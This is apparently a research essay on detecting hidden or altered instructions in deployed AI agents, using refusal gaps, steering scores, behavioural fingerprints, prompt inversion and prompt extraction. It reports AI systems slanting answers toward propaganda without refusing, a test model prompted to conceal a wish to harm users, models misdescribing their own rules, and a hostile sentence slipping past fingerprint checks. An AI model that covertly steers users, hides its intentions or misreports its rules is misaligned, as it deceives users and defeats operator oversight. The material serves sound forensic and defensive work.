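A first check on whether chance could produce this uses the sensitive requests alone. Going from 4 refusals to 14 could mean that 10 requests flipped to refusal, or that 11 did and 1 flipped the other way. In the second case, the exact McNemar test, which is meant for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 12 requests that flipped and leaves out the 28 whose verdict stayed the same. If nothing about the agent has changed, each flip is as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of 11 or more heads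 in 12 tosses is 13/4,096. Doubling it to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives 26/4,096, a p-value of about 0.006.

That p-value covers only the sensitive requests, so it would be just as low if the agent had begun to refuse everything. To test whether the gap widened, the prober has to compare pairs. Suppose the one extra benign refusal was the only change on the benign side, and it fell in a pair whose sensitive half stayed the same. Then the gap widened in 11 pairs and narrowed in 2, and the same coin-toss reasoning gives a p-value of about 0.022. This is still good evidence, though weaker than the first p-value suggests. A 95% confidence interval for the 22.5-point increase in the gap runs from roughly 6 to 39 points. If the prober had tested 20 subjects because they didn't know which one to suspect, the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.0025, and neither p-value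 would fall below it.

Counting majorities also loses information. If the agent used to refuse a request once in ten tries and now refuses it four times in ten, the majority verdict is the same on both dates. The prober can instead keep the refusal rates, calculate *D* for each pair and run a permutation test like the one on embeddings, swapping the two dates within randomly chosen pairs.

The number of pairs matters as much as the number of samples. Frank first screened 46 models with 8 prompts per condition, and the results suggested that many, including some from outside China, treated the Chinese subjects differently. He then repeated the screen with 32 prompts per condition.

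| Model | Gap with 8 prompts | Gap with 32 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot Kimi-K2 | +88 points | +9 points |
| DeepSeek v3-0324 | +75 points | −3 points |
| MiniMax | +61 points | 0 points |
| Baidu ERNIE | −50 points | +74 points |

Of the 38 models that returned usable data, 29 ended up with gaps within 10 points of zero, and only four had gaps above 20 points. Frank attributes the swings to the small number of prompts, since with 8 prompts a single flipped answer moves the gap by 12.5 points.

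That can't be the whole explanation for ERNIE. A gap of −50 points on 8 pairs means ERNIE refused four more Western prompts than Chinese ones. If the larger set included those 8 pairs, the gap could have reached at most 20/32, or 62.5 points, even if ERNIE had refused all 24 new Chinese prompts and answered all 24 parallels. So ERNIE must have answered some of the original prompts differently the second time, unless failed requests distorted the counts. A prober needs both more pairs and more samples per request, because they solve different problems.

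### Asking only about the topic

A test can also keep a request's subject and remove everything else that might provoke a refusal, whereas a matched pair keeps the form and changes the subject. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, built PSP, a set of 3,600 politically sensitive prompts. Half come from tweets that X removed or withheld, and the other half come from extending to other countries the public Chinese set that Naseh and colleagues examined. Yadav and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract each prompt's topics, then put them into a fixed question, "Can you answer questions about …?" The question is harmless whatever the topic, so they count a refusal as censorship.

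All seven models that Yadav and colleagues tested refused the topic-only version less often. GPT-4o's refusal rate fell from 37.4% to 7%, and Qwen 2.5 32B's fell from 38.7% to 4.8%. The proportional drop was smallest for a version of DeepSeek R1 (25.8% to 11.8%) and Llama 3.1 8B (63.1% to 26.7%). The researchers conclude that these two models actively censor.

The figure for Llama does not support that. Llama gave irrelevant or nonsensical responses to 87% of the topic-only questions, and the refusal rate excludes these. Complete refusals made up 3.45% of all its responses, or 26.7% of the 13% that made sense. It gave no irrelevant or nonsensical responses to the original prompts, so something about the short question seems to have caused them. Counted over all responses, Llama refused less often than GPT-4o.

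Topic-only questions are useful for detecting tampering because they take little effort to ask and a changed answer is hard to explain away. If the bank's agent used to agree to answer questions about disputed charges and now declines, the wording of the question doesn't explain the change. However, an agent can agree and then give slanted answers. Yadav and colleagues designed PSP to detect only explicit refusals and excluded selective framing and omission. A later section covers other problems with asking an agent about its own policy.

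### Steering without refusal

The omission is serious because steering was much more common than refusal wherever researchers looked for both. Naseh and colleagues collected around 10,000 prompts that DeepSeek R1 censors, and in 97.3% of cases the model gave a stock statement favourable to the Chinese government. It explicitly refused the other 2.7%, so a prober who searched the responses for apologies would have missed almost all of the censorship.

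Frank measured the two separately on nine open models, using 16 accusatory or provocative prompts in Chinese. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored every answer from 1 (neutral and informative) to 5 (pure propaganda that denies established facts). Qwen, Alibaba's model family, gave the most striking results.

| Model | Release | Refused | Average steering score of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
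| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

Every model scored about 1 on the Western parallels. Between 2025 and 2026, Qwen's answers became as slanted as the scale allows, but someone who tracked only refusals would have concluded that it had become much more open.

The trend is weaker than Frank's summary suggests. Steering was already at 4.33 in the oldest model, so it had little room to rise, and refusals went up before they went down. In a set of 16, a single refusal changes the rate by 6 points, and the automated judge flagged two of Qwen3.5-9B's answers as partly resembling refusals. Frank himself calls the trend suggestive. The evidence that low refusal can coexist with heavy steering is much firmer, because it doesn't depend on a trend or an automated judge. Human raters read 128 answers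 in Chinese from four models. Qwen2.5-7B refused nothing, and 94% of its answers repeated party framing. GLM-4-9B refused 12% and was accurate in 88%. Ranking the two by refusals would therefore make GLM-4-9B look more censored.

Pan and Xu found other ways that models withhold an answer without refusing. They asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. Some answers disputed the premise of the question, and others left out the main point, such as an account of internet controls that never mentioned blocked websites. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the models from outside China. A model that knows little about a subject can also fabricate an answer by mistake, which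 is another reason to compare its answer with the one it gives to a benign request of equal difficulty.

The effect was milder in the books experiment. Yu and colleagues counted 30 refusals in 40,800 responses, or 0.07%. Instead of refusing, the models added warnings such as "mature content" more often to answers about restricted books, by 8.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and up to 15.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gap depended heavily on the request. When prompted for a book's most controversial or explicit scenes, the models attached warnings to both groups and the gap disappeared. The gap was largest, at 19 points, when the prompt was for a library note on why the book had been challenged. Only one group of books had been challenged, so this wording probably created some of the gap. A prober should use several wordings, none of which implies that the subject is controversial.

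Averaging the steering scores of the answers that remain after removing refusals, as Frank does, can mislead. If an altered instruction made the bank's agent refuse the ten dispute requests it used to answer most evasively, its average steering score would improve, because its worst answers would no longer be in the average. It is safer to report the refusal gap, the steering gap and the share of requests that received a straight answer, since that share falls whether the agent refuses or slants its answers.

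Some steering favours one side of a dispute, and pairing requests from opposing sides exposes it better than pairing a sensitive request with a benign one. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics, for example a request for an argument in favour of one American party's healthcare policy and a request for the same argument about the other's. A grader compares the depth and quality of the two answers and scores refusals separately. A prober could have used a similar design to detect the February 2025 edit to Grok, by asking which sources accuse Elon Musk of spreading misinformation, asking the same about another billionaire with a comparable record, and counting the sources in each answer. This comparison could have shown a gap even if Grok answered both questions.

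### Errors in the scoring

Refusals are fairly easy to score. Pan and Xu counted a response as a refusal if it was under 100 characters and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot", and this rule agreed with human and AI judgements more than 90% of the time. Judging whether an answer was steered requires reading it, and when there are hundreds of answers, another language model usually does the reading.

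Frank compared the judges on 96 answers, two-thirds of them from models whose internals he had altered. A human rater found political evasion in 16% of the answers, compared with 32% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 45% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The rater agreed with Gemini on 14 of the 43 answers it labelled evasive, and considered most of the others partly factual, generic or accurate. The judges agreed well on answers about Tiananmen but poorly on those about the Uyghurs.

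These figures show why a prober should track the change in the gap and be wary of the gap itself. Gemini caught 14 of the 15 answers that the human judged evasive, but it also flagged 29 of the 81 (36%) that the human did not. If it raised no false alarms on benign subjects, it would report a gap of 36 points for an agent that evades nothing. The same false alarms would occur at the baseline, so they cancel in *D*, but they still make *D* smaller when evasion rises. A judge with these error rates would measure a true 20-point rise in evasion as only about 11.5 points, because it would have flagged some of the newly evasive answers anyway.

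The cancellation works only if the judge is the same on both dates. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on the even-handedness of a pair 92% of the time and with Claude Opus 4.1 94% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that when Claude and GPT-5 differed, Claude seemed to put more weight on whether the two answers were comparable in substance and presentation. Agreement between models also doesn't prove accuracy, since Gemini and Claude Haiku both found far more evasion than Frank's human rater did. The prober should store the baseline answers in full and have one judge score old and new answers in a single shuffled batch, without dates. A person should read a sample of the answers. Someone should also check that the judge will score them, because several leading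 models refused when Frank asked them to classify answers about Chinese politics.

### Whether a gap comes from hidden instructions

Most of the gaps in these experiments did not come from hidden instructions. Frank downloaded his nine main models and examined them himself, so no operator could add instructions. He found a pattern in the models' internal numbers that corresponds to political sensitivity and removed it from four models. The censorship stopped, and three of the four then gave mostly accurate answers. In a follow-up, *How Alignment Routes* (2026), he traced refusals in three small models to a few components, one of which detects the content and triggers others that strengthen the refusal. Naseh and colleagues likewise found that R1 censors when people run it on their own computers.

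A model can show a gap even when its maker has no wish to censor. GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English, according to Osmonbekov (2026, *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*). The most likely cause is their training text, since Chinese censorship has shaped much of what is available in Chinese. Amazon's Nova had a gap of 38 points in Frank's larger screen, and he suggests only that something in its training data may be responsible.

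A refusal can also come from a filter outside the model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes filters on the company's servers that monitor prompts and answers in DeepSeek's official app and interrupt or overwrite responses about Taiwan's status. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3 Max returned an HTTP 400 error, the code for a bad request, on sensitive prompts, which suggests that a filter stopped them before they reached the model. Frank left out eight models with too many errors, including several from the Qwen family, and so may have discarded some of the strongest censorship in his screen. A prober should count errors as a separate outcome and compare their rates within pairs. Pan and Xu also saw Baidu's ERNIE Bot close a conversation and delete it, which a test that sends single requests through an API would not reveal.

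A gap on a single date is therefore evidence of a policy, but it shows very little about where the policy comes from. The baseline in *D* partly solves this. A taboo trained into the model, or a filter running on both dates, contributes equally to both gaps and cancels out. The effect of anything that changed between the dates remains, including changes to the filter or the model. A new model can matter a lot. In the Qwen table, refusals on the same 16 prompts rose from 1 to 4 and then fell to 0 as Alibaba released new versions. If the bank's provider had upgraded the model between the two dates, the upgrade might have caused the 22.5 points.

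A clean copy, meaning the same model without the suspect instructions, deals with this better. The New York Times used one to examine Grok in 2025. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers to the political*, the newspaper's reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through the API and swapped in the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to choose under the prompt of 16 May but named the left under a July prompt that encouraged "politically incorrect" answers. A version sold to businesses without these prompts gave much more neutral answers to the same questions. Since the reporters changed only the prompt, it is the best explanation for the shift.

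The Times's result also shows a problem with averaging over subjects. By 11 July the answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions. According to the Times passage reproduced in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025), about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. These shifts would have partly cancelled out in a single overall score.

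In the bank example, the prober would send the 40 pairs to the clean copy on the same day as the second test. A gap of about 30 points there would mean that the model itself avoids disputes. A gap of about 7.5 points would mean that the cause is something outside the model, such as the system prompt, the chat template, a retrieved document or a filter, but would not show which.

A clean copy is hard to get. The Times could get one because xAI publishes its prompts, though the published versions did not always match the ones in use. Anyone can download an open model, but the bank's provider may run it with different settings. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) compares companies that host the same open models and finds that context length, compatibility and error handling vary materially between them. A prober can allow for this by testing copies from two or three hosts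 and treating the spread of their gaps as noise. With a closed model, the only available copy is usually the maker's own API, where the maker may add its own prefix. *Six misconceptions* concludes that outsiders cannot observe where a closed model's own behaviour ends and external filtering begins.

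## Recognising a known system prompt from an agent's responses

An operator can make a clean copy of its agent much more easily than an outsider can. The bank has the system prompt it approved and can run that prompt on the same model in a test environment. It can then check whether the live agent is running the same prompt.

Most research on this problem, including Prompt Detective, aims to catch rivals who copy a company's system prompt. These rivals can reword the prompt, so the methods have to recognise reworded copies.

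### A fingerprint made of average answers

Black-Box Behavioral Fingerprinting, which Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) present in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, uses the known prompt and one unrelated prompt from the same field that sets a different task. For a prompt that answers medical exam questions, their unrelated prompt designs courses for medical students. The bank could use a prompt for an agent that trains new branch staff. The steps are:

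1. Run the approved prompt, ask each question three times and average the embeddings of the three answers. The resulting list of vectors, one per question, is the fingerprint.
2. Do the same with the unrelated prompt.
3. For each question *k*, compute the cosine similarity between the two average vectors. Call it *uₖ*.
4. Ask the live agent the same questions three times each, average the embeddings and compute their similarity to the fingerprint. Call it *sₖ*.
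5. Subtract to get the gap, *dₖ* = *sₖ* − *uₖ*.
6. Report a match if the gap is positive for more than half of the questions.

The subtraction is needed because any two banking agents will explain a direct debit in much the same way. If *sₖ* and *uₖ* are both 0.97 for a question about direct debits, the gap is zero, so the high similarity is not evidence for the approved prompt. If a question about a double charge gives 0.93 and 0.78, the gap of 0.15 favours the approved prompt.

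Chen and colleagues tested the method on eight standard question sets, using 250 questions from each. For each set they wrote an original prompt, a paraphrase to stand in for a stolen copy, and an unrelated prompt. They took fingerprints on four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Plus) and ran the suspect on each of the four. This produced 128 setups and 288,000 responses.

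Averaged over seven sets, the choice of prompt explained 24.4% of the variation in how similar the answers were. The share was 42.9% for school maths problems, where prompts lead to different ways of setting out the working, but only 1.7% for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

Detection is reported as AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen score from the copied prompt is higher than a randomly chosen score from the unrelated one. Suppose three questions give scores of 0.12, 0.08 and 0.02 under the copy, and 0.05, 0.01 and −0.03 under the unrelated prompt. The copy has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairings, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

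| Model the suspect runs on | Fingerprint from the same model | Fingerprint from another model (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.967 | 0.845 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.875 | 0.708 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.867 | 0.681 |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.796 | 0.665 |
| Average | 0.876 | 0.725 |

An operator usually knows which model it has paid for, so the higher figures apply unless someone has also swapped the model. These AUCs are for single questions, and combining several questions should raise them.

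### How far to trust the vote

Chen and colleagues give a formula for the benefit of combining questions. If each question independently gives a positive gap for a true copy with probability *p*, which must be above one half, a majority vote over *T* questions recognises the copy with a probability of at least

1 − exp(−2*T*(*p* − ½)²).

Across all their setups, 78.6% of questions gave a positive gap for the copy. With 25 questions the formula gives at least 98.3%, and an exact calculation gives more than 99.9%.

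That figure is too optimistic, because 78.6% is an average over setups that worked very well and setups that failed. If half of the setups had a rate of 98.6% and half had 58.6%, the average would be the same, but the vote would recognise the copy only about 80% of the time in the weaker half. In 11 of the 128 setups the AUC was 0.5 or lower, and asking more questions in those setups would help little or not at all.

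The formula also leaves out false matches, where the agent is running another prompt but the vote still matches it to the approved one. This is the more serious error for an operator looking for tampering. Chen and colleagues expect the gap to average about zero when the agent runs an unrelated prompt. If positive and negative gaps are then equally likely, a majority vote will give a false match half the time. They do not report how often this happened. The bank could require 18 positive gaps out of 25 instead of 13, which under the same assumptions would cut false matches to about 2% and still recognise a true copy about 85% of the time.

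### Choosing informative questions

A question helps to recognise a prompt only if different prompts lead to different answers. Chen and colleagues therefore rank candidate questions by *uₖ*, the similarity between answers under the approved prompt and answers under unrelated prompts, and keep the ones with the lowest values. The bank can do this before sending the live agent anything, and can reuse the list for later checks. The average gap for a true copy was 0.199 for questions with *uₖ* below 0.7, but only 0.011 for those with *uₖ* above 0.85.

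Part of the reported correlation of −0.516 between *uₖ* and the gap arises because the gap is calculated by subtracting *uₖ*. Tests on new questions are better evidence. In one, a rule derived from ranking 125 MMLU questions raised the AUC on 125 others from 0.878 to 0.980. Across all such tests, the gain averaged 0.045 on the same model and 0.120 across models. In a trial on MMLU with Claude, 25 questions were enough for reliable detection, so a check sends the live agent 75 requests.

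The method failed more often when the questions didn't suit the prompt. One of the eight sets was supposed to contain legal contracts, but the software loaded general reading passages instead, without any warning. The prompts about analysing contracts then had little to act on, and five of the 11 failures came from this set, including the only failure on the same model. A bank that tested its support prompt with trivia questions could have the same problem.

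Answers also have to be long enough to show the prompt's influence. Three more failures came from labelling film reviews as positive or negative, where answers were often under 50 tokens. When the fingerprint came from Claude and the suspect ran on GPT-4o mini, the AUC on this task was 0.239, so the copied prompt usually looked less like the original than the unrelated prompt did. Chen and colleagues recommend answers of more than 50 tokens for comparisons across models.

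### Comparing whole conversations

A list of exam questions could alert whoever altered an agent that someone is testing it. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) uses ordinary conversations instead, with the aim of tracing scam bots. A small language model plays the customer in exchanges such as booking a flight or returning a damaged item, and the investigators analyse only the target agent's side. They collected 240,000 of these conversations from six models and 40 system prompts.

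A classifier that looks at word choice, punctuation and sentence length identified the model behind the agent from a few turns with 98% accuracy. It chose from a fixed list of six models, so it would misidentify any model not on the list. Identifying the prompt from 20 candidates, where guessing would give 5% accuracy, was harder. The best accuracy for any model was 63%, and accuracy for the two GPT-OSS models and Llama 3.1 8B was about 20%. This approach also needs about 1,000 labelled conversations for each combination of model and prompt.

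For prompts that the investigators have never seen, White and colleagues also trained a cross-encoder, a classifier that reads two conversations together and estimates the probability that the same model and system prompt produced both. They trained it on 15 prompts and tested it on five others, always on pairs from the same model. The AUC was 0.768 with one conversation from each agent and 0.943 with 50. An operator could hold 50 conversations with its clean copy and 50 with the live agent, without needing the unrelated prompt.

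The appendix also gives error rates, which are more useful than the AUC for deciding how many conversations to collect. With false matches limited to 1%, the classifier recognised 23% of true matches from one pair of conversations, 67% from ten and 90% from 50. A second set of thresholds, apparently based on counting votes instead of combining the scores, did much worse, recognising 76% of true matches from 50 pairs and allowing 7% false matches.

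Several short conversations are better than one long one for recognising a prompt. The AUC was about 0.2 lower with only the first turn of each conversation than with three turns. In 24-turn conversations, the AUC was 0.88 for the first three turns and about 0.77 for stretches that went past the sixth turn, so the prompt seems to influence the wording less as a conversation goes on.

### Why a tampered prompt can still match

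Suppose someone adds "Do not bring up disputes unless the customer does" to the bank's prompt and leaves the rest intact. The bank runs the fingerprint test with 25 questions, three of which are about unfamiliar charges. The results might look like this:

| Questions | Live agent's similarity to the fingerprint | Unrelated prompt's similarity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 on other banking matters | 0.95 | 0.80 | +0.15 |
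| 3 on unfamiliar charges | 0.75 | 0.80 | −0.05 |

The gap is positive for 22 of the 25 questions, so the test reports a match, as it would even under the stricter threshold of 18. Looking at individual questions may not help much either, because in the trials a true copy failed to give a positive gap on 21% of questions, or about five in 25. Three failures would look like a good result unless someone noticed that all three questions were about the same subject.

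The fingerprint test measures whether the live agent is closer to the approved prompt than to an unrelated one, so an approved prompt with one added hostile sentence will nearly always pass. Chen and colleagues designed the test to ignore differences in wording, and its AUC stayed at 0.889 or higher even after GPT-4o mini had completely rewritten the copied prompts.

Neither study tested a malicious sentence added to an otherwise intact prompt. Chen and colleagues came closest when they put a short addition at the start of the copied prompt to see whether a thief could escape detection. They tried this on MMLU and on MNLI, which needs only a short answer on whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives the AUC for each.

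| Added to the start of the copied prompt | MMLU | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.855 | 0.978 |
| An instruction to reason step by step | 0.792 | 0.958 |
| An instruction to use a formal academic tone | 0.863 | 0.547 |
| Random padding | 0.838 | 0.771 |

Adding one sentence about tone reduced detection on MNLI almost to chance, probably because tone makes up much of a short answer, but it made no real difference on MMLU. This sensitivity to tone makes it harder to identify a stolen prompt. It also makes the score a poor measure of tampering, because a harmless request for formality can break a match while a rule that suppresses one subject can leave it intact.

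White and colleagues tested removing sentences from prompts, but not adding them. For five of their prompts, they wrote variants and trained classifiers to tell each one from the original. The classifiers distinguished two-sentence summaries with nearly 99% accuracy. Accuracy fell below 80% for paraphrases and for variants that kept only the first and last sentences, where guessing gives 50%. This may be partly because all their prompts describe a manner of answering, such as concise, playful or diplomatic, so the first and last sentences can preserve most of the effect. None contains a rule about what to recommend or leave out, which a tamperer would be likely to change. The cross-encoder was tested only on the original versions of five prompts, so its AUC is little evidence of how well it distinguishes near copies.

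Planted marks have the same weakness. An owner can put a conditional instruction in a prompt so that a secret request makes the agent produce a distinctive string. In *PromptCOS*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) planted such marks and then tried to suppress them by appending instructions such as "Do not produce suspicious output!", but the marks still appeared. *SkillCODER* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) marks skills, the longer instruction documents that agents load for particular tasks. On open models, it still identified the owner at least 96% of the time after the text was paraphrased, compressed, reordered or partly deleted. If a mark disappears, the operator has good reason to think that someone has replaced the prompt, but a prompt that still produces its mark could contain any number of extra sentences.

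A test for any change, such as the permutation test on embeddings, is better at detecting added sentences, and Kröger and Barkett used it to catch nearly all of the sentences they added. The two kinds of test are more informative together. If the live agent matches the approved prompt but its answers also differ detectably from the clean copy's, it is probably running an edited version of that prompt, though a model update could produce the same results.

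The bank could also adapt the fingerprint test by replacing the unrelated prompt with a tampered one, such as the approved prompt plus the sentence about disputes. A positive gap would then mean that the live agent is closer to the approved prompt than to the tampered one. The rule for choosing questions would pick those on which the added sentence makes the most difference. Neither study tried this, and the smaller differences would require more than three answers per question. The bank would have to guess roughly what the added sentence says.

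## Reconstructing unknown instructions and questioning the agent

The bank could test for a sentence about disputes because it already suspected one. An outsider who notices that an agent's answers have changed usually has no such guess. They can work backwards from the agent's ordinary answers to a likely prompt, or ask the agent what its instructions are. Both methods produce a candidate text that may be wrong and needs testing.

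### Working backwards from ordinary answers

Language model inversion means recovering a prompt from a model's output. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained a model, called an inverter, to do this for Llama 2 7B. The inverter took the probabilities that Llama gave to every possible next token and predicted the prompt that had produced them. It recovered 27% of the test prompts exactly. Its average BLEU score, which measures how many short runs of words two texts share, was 59 out of 100.

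Few services reveal these probabilities. For the chat version of Llama, an inverter that saw only a text answer had a BLEU score of 26 instead of 58 and recovered no prompt exactly. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, made up for the missing probabilities by using many answers. Their method, output2prompt, has four steps:

1. Have a language model write 25,000 system prompts, based on the names and descriptions of real apps in OpenAI's GPT Store.
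2. Run each prompt on GPT-3.5 and send four ordinary requests, such as one for 16 example questions that a user could ask. This gives 64 short answers per prompt.
3. Train a small language model to read the 64 answers and write the prompt.
4. Send the same four requests to the suspect agent and give its answers to the inverter.

Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, needed much less training data. A language model already maps prompts to answers, and they argue that its internal workings can also support mapping answers back to prompts. They therefore used the original model to write the recovered prompt, and trained only a smaller component that converts the answers into numbers the model can work from. Their method, Inv²A, requires the model's weights, so a prober can use it only on an agent that runs on a downloadable model.

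| Method and test prompts | BLEU | Embedding similarity (out of 100) | GPT-4o's rating of the match (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| output2prompt, 1,000 synthetic prompts on GPT-3.5 | 36.8 | 98.1 | 99.0 |
| output2prompt, 29 real GPT Store prompts | 6.4 | 89.9 | 65.5 |
| output2prompt, 500 synthetic prompts on Llama 2 | 21.3 | 91.4 | 79.2 |
| Inv²A, the same 500 prompts | 24.3 | 92.8 | 94.2 |

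The last two rows can be compared with each other but not with the first two, because they come from Ye and colleagues, who used eight answers per prompt. Both methods recover the gist of a prompt but rarely its exact wording. Inv²A recovered two of the 500 prompts word for word, and output2prompt recovered none.

The embedding similarities are less impressive than they look. In the tests by Morris and colleagues, GPT-3.5's guesses reached a similarity of 75 even though they shared almost no wording with the true prompts (a BLEU score of 2.7). The figures for real prompts matter most to a prober, and they are much lower than those for synthetic prompts, although they come from only 29 prompts.

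Someone looking for tampering also needs the details, which the inverter tends to drop. output2prompt produces about 200 tokens however long the original is. For prompts averaging 433 tokens, its reconstructions averaged 204, and a summary that short can easily omit a single hostile sentence. The four requests are also mainly about the agent's purpose, so a rule about disputes would hardly affect the answers. A prober would have to add requests on the suspected subject, and would probably have to train the inverter on prompts that contain restrictive rules. Zhang and colleagues also note that if a prompt tells the agent to change roles when the user types a certain word, the inverter will miss that instruction unless the prober knows the word.

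### Several prompts, one behaviour

An inverter writes one prompt, but many prompts can lead to the same answers. For example, "3-1" and "1+1" both produce "2". Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, build this into their definition of the problem. Given a response *y*, they look for any member of the set

*X*(*y*) = {*x* : *d*(*P*(· | *x*), *y*) ≤ δ}.

Here *P*(· | *x*) is the distribution of responses to the prompt *x*, *d* measures how far those responses are from *y*, and δ is the largest difference that still counts as a match. The inverter learns to predict the previous token instead of the next one, so it can process a response in reverse and then generate the prompt that preceded it. Running it several times produces several candidate prompts.

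Suppose the bank's agent no longer mentions disputes when customers ask about charges they don't recognise. At least three instructions would explain this.

| Possible instruction | "I don't recognise this charge" | "How do I dispute a charge?" | "How do I replace my card?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not bring up disputes unless the customer does | No mention of disputes | Full explanation | Full explanation |
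| Send customers with charge problems to the merchant | No mention of disputes | Refers them to the merchant | Full explanation |
| Keep every answer under 40 words | No mention of disputes | Brief explanation | Brief explanation |

The prober cannot tell these instructions apart by asking about an unfamiliar charge, but can do so with the other two questions. The difference matters because a limit on length is probably ordinary customisation. A reconstruction based only on answers about unfamiliar charges could match any of the three instructions, so the prober should treat it as a hypothesis.

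### Running the guess on a clean copy

The prober can test a reconstructed prompt by running it and checking whether it reproduces the behaviour. With a clean copy of the model, the procedure is:

1. Run the candidate prompt on the clean copy. Run the copy again without the suspected instruction, as a control.
2. Send the suspect agent and both versions of the copy a new set of questions, several times each.
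3. Compare the suspect's answers with those of each version, by counting refusals and omissions or with the permutation test on embeddings.
4. If several candidates still fit, look for a question to which their copies respond differently, and send it to the suspect.

The questions have to be new because the prober chose the candidate sentence to fit the old answers. Suppose the suspect mentions disputes in 3 of 40 new answers, the control in 31 of 40, and the copy with the candidate sentence in 4 of 40. The sentence then accounts for the omission. If each gave only ten answers, and the suspect mentioned disputes once and the copy four times, the p-value would be about 0.30, so finding no significant difference would be weak evidence that the suspect and the copy behave alike.

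*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) applies this check to an extreme case. The researchers told a model to love a certain animal and had it continue number sequences, with no visible reference to any animal. Their method, SALVE, then searched for a prompt that made 10,000 of these samples as probable as possible. The recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs across four datasets. Using the recovered prompts as system prompts changed the model's stated favourite animal accordingly. SALVE needs the model's weights, and 10,000 samples are many more than most probers could collect unnoticed. But the experiment shows that a prompt can leave recoverable traces in text that looks unrelated to it.

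### Scoring a list of candidates

A prober who has a short list of candidates can also score them without a clean copy. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, does this with a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no training as an assistant. Amram writes a paragraph describing the assistant under each candidate prompt, and measures how probable the suspect's answer is when it follows each description. For candidates A and B, a question *q* and an answer *x*, the score is

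Λ(*x*) = log *P*(*x* | A, *q*) − log *P*(*x* | B, *q*).

A score of 0.7 means the answer is about twice as probable under A as under B. One answer is usually weak evidence, so Amram adds up the scores for answers to different questions. In a test with number sequences, single answers separated two prompts with an AUC of 0.62. If the scores are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, adding up 30 of them should raise the AUC to about 0.95. Amram measured 0.96.

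The most relevant test used a model whose prompt gave it a secret desire to harm the user but told it to act helpfully because it had no opportunity to do harm. The model answered everyday dilemmas, such as what to do with too much change from a cashier, and Amram removed every answer that looked even slightly suspicious. Over 30 answers, the base model distinguished this model from one without the prompt with an AUC of 0.94. Amram also showed both prompts to the model that had written the answers and asked it which prompt had produced each one. Its AUC was 0.36, worse than guessing, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.48. An agent can therefore fail to recognise the effect of its own instructions even when it is not trying to hide anything.

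With six candidates, the base model picked the right one 56% of the time from 30 answers, compared with 17% for guessing. The descriptions must be specific, because a vague one mostly detects that there is some prompt. For example, a longer version of "The assistant has a hidden intention" also gave a perfect AUC for a model that had only been told to love owls. The scores also overstate the strength of the evidence. Amram used only small 7B models and tested intentions and tastes, not rules about what to leave out.

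### Asking the agent about its own rules

Asking the agent for its instructions takes much less work than any of these methods, and in February 2025 it revealed the actual wording of Grok's altered instructions. Researchers have also developed prompt-extraction attacks, which try to make a model print instructions its operator wants to keep private. Their success varies a lot between models and defences.

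In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) measured how well models' descriptions of their safety rules match their behaviour. For each of 45 categories, such as copyright infringement or hate speech, Mittal asked four models when they refuse, when they comply and whether the framing of a request matters. DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the four, sorted the stated rules into types, such as absolute rules. Mittal then sent the models test requests in fresh conversations and calculated how often their responses matched what the stated rules predicted.

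| Model | Match with stated rules | Match where the model claimed to refuse everything | Categories without a usable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.80 | 0.78 | 13 of 45 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0 |

DeepSeek, for example, stated that it refuses all requests for religious proselytising, then wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism and complied with every other test request in that category. o4-mini would not describe its rules for 29% of the categories, and sometimes replied only that it couldn't share them.

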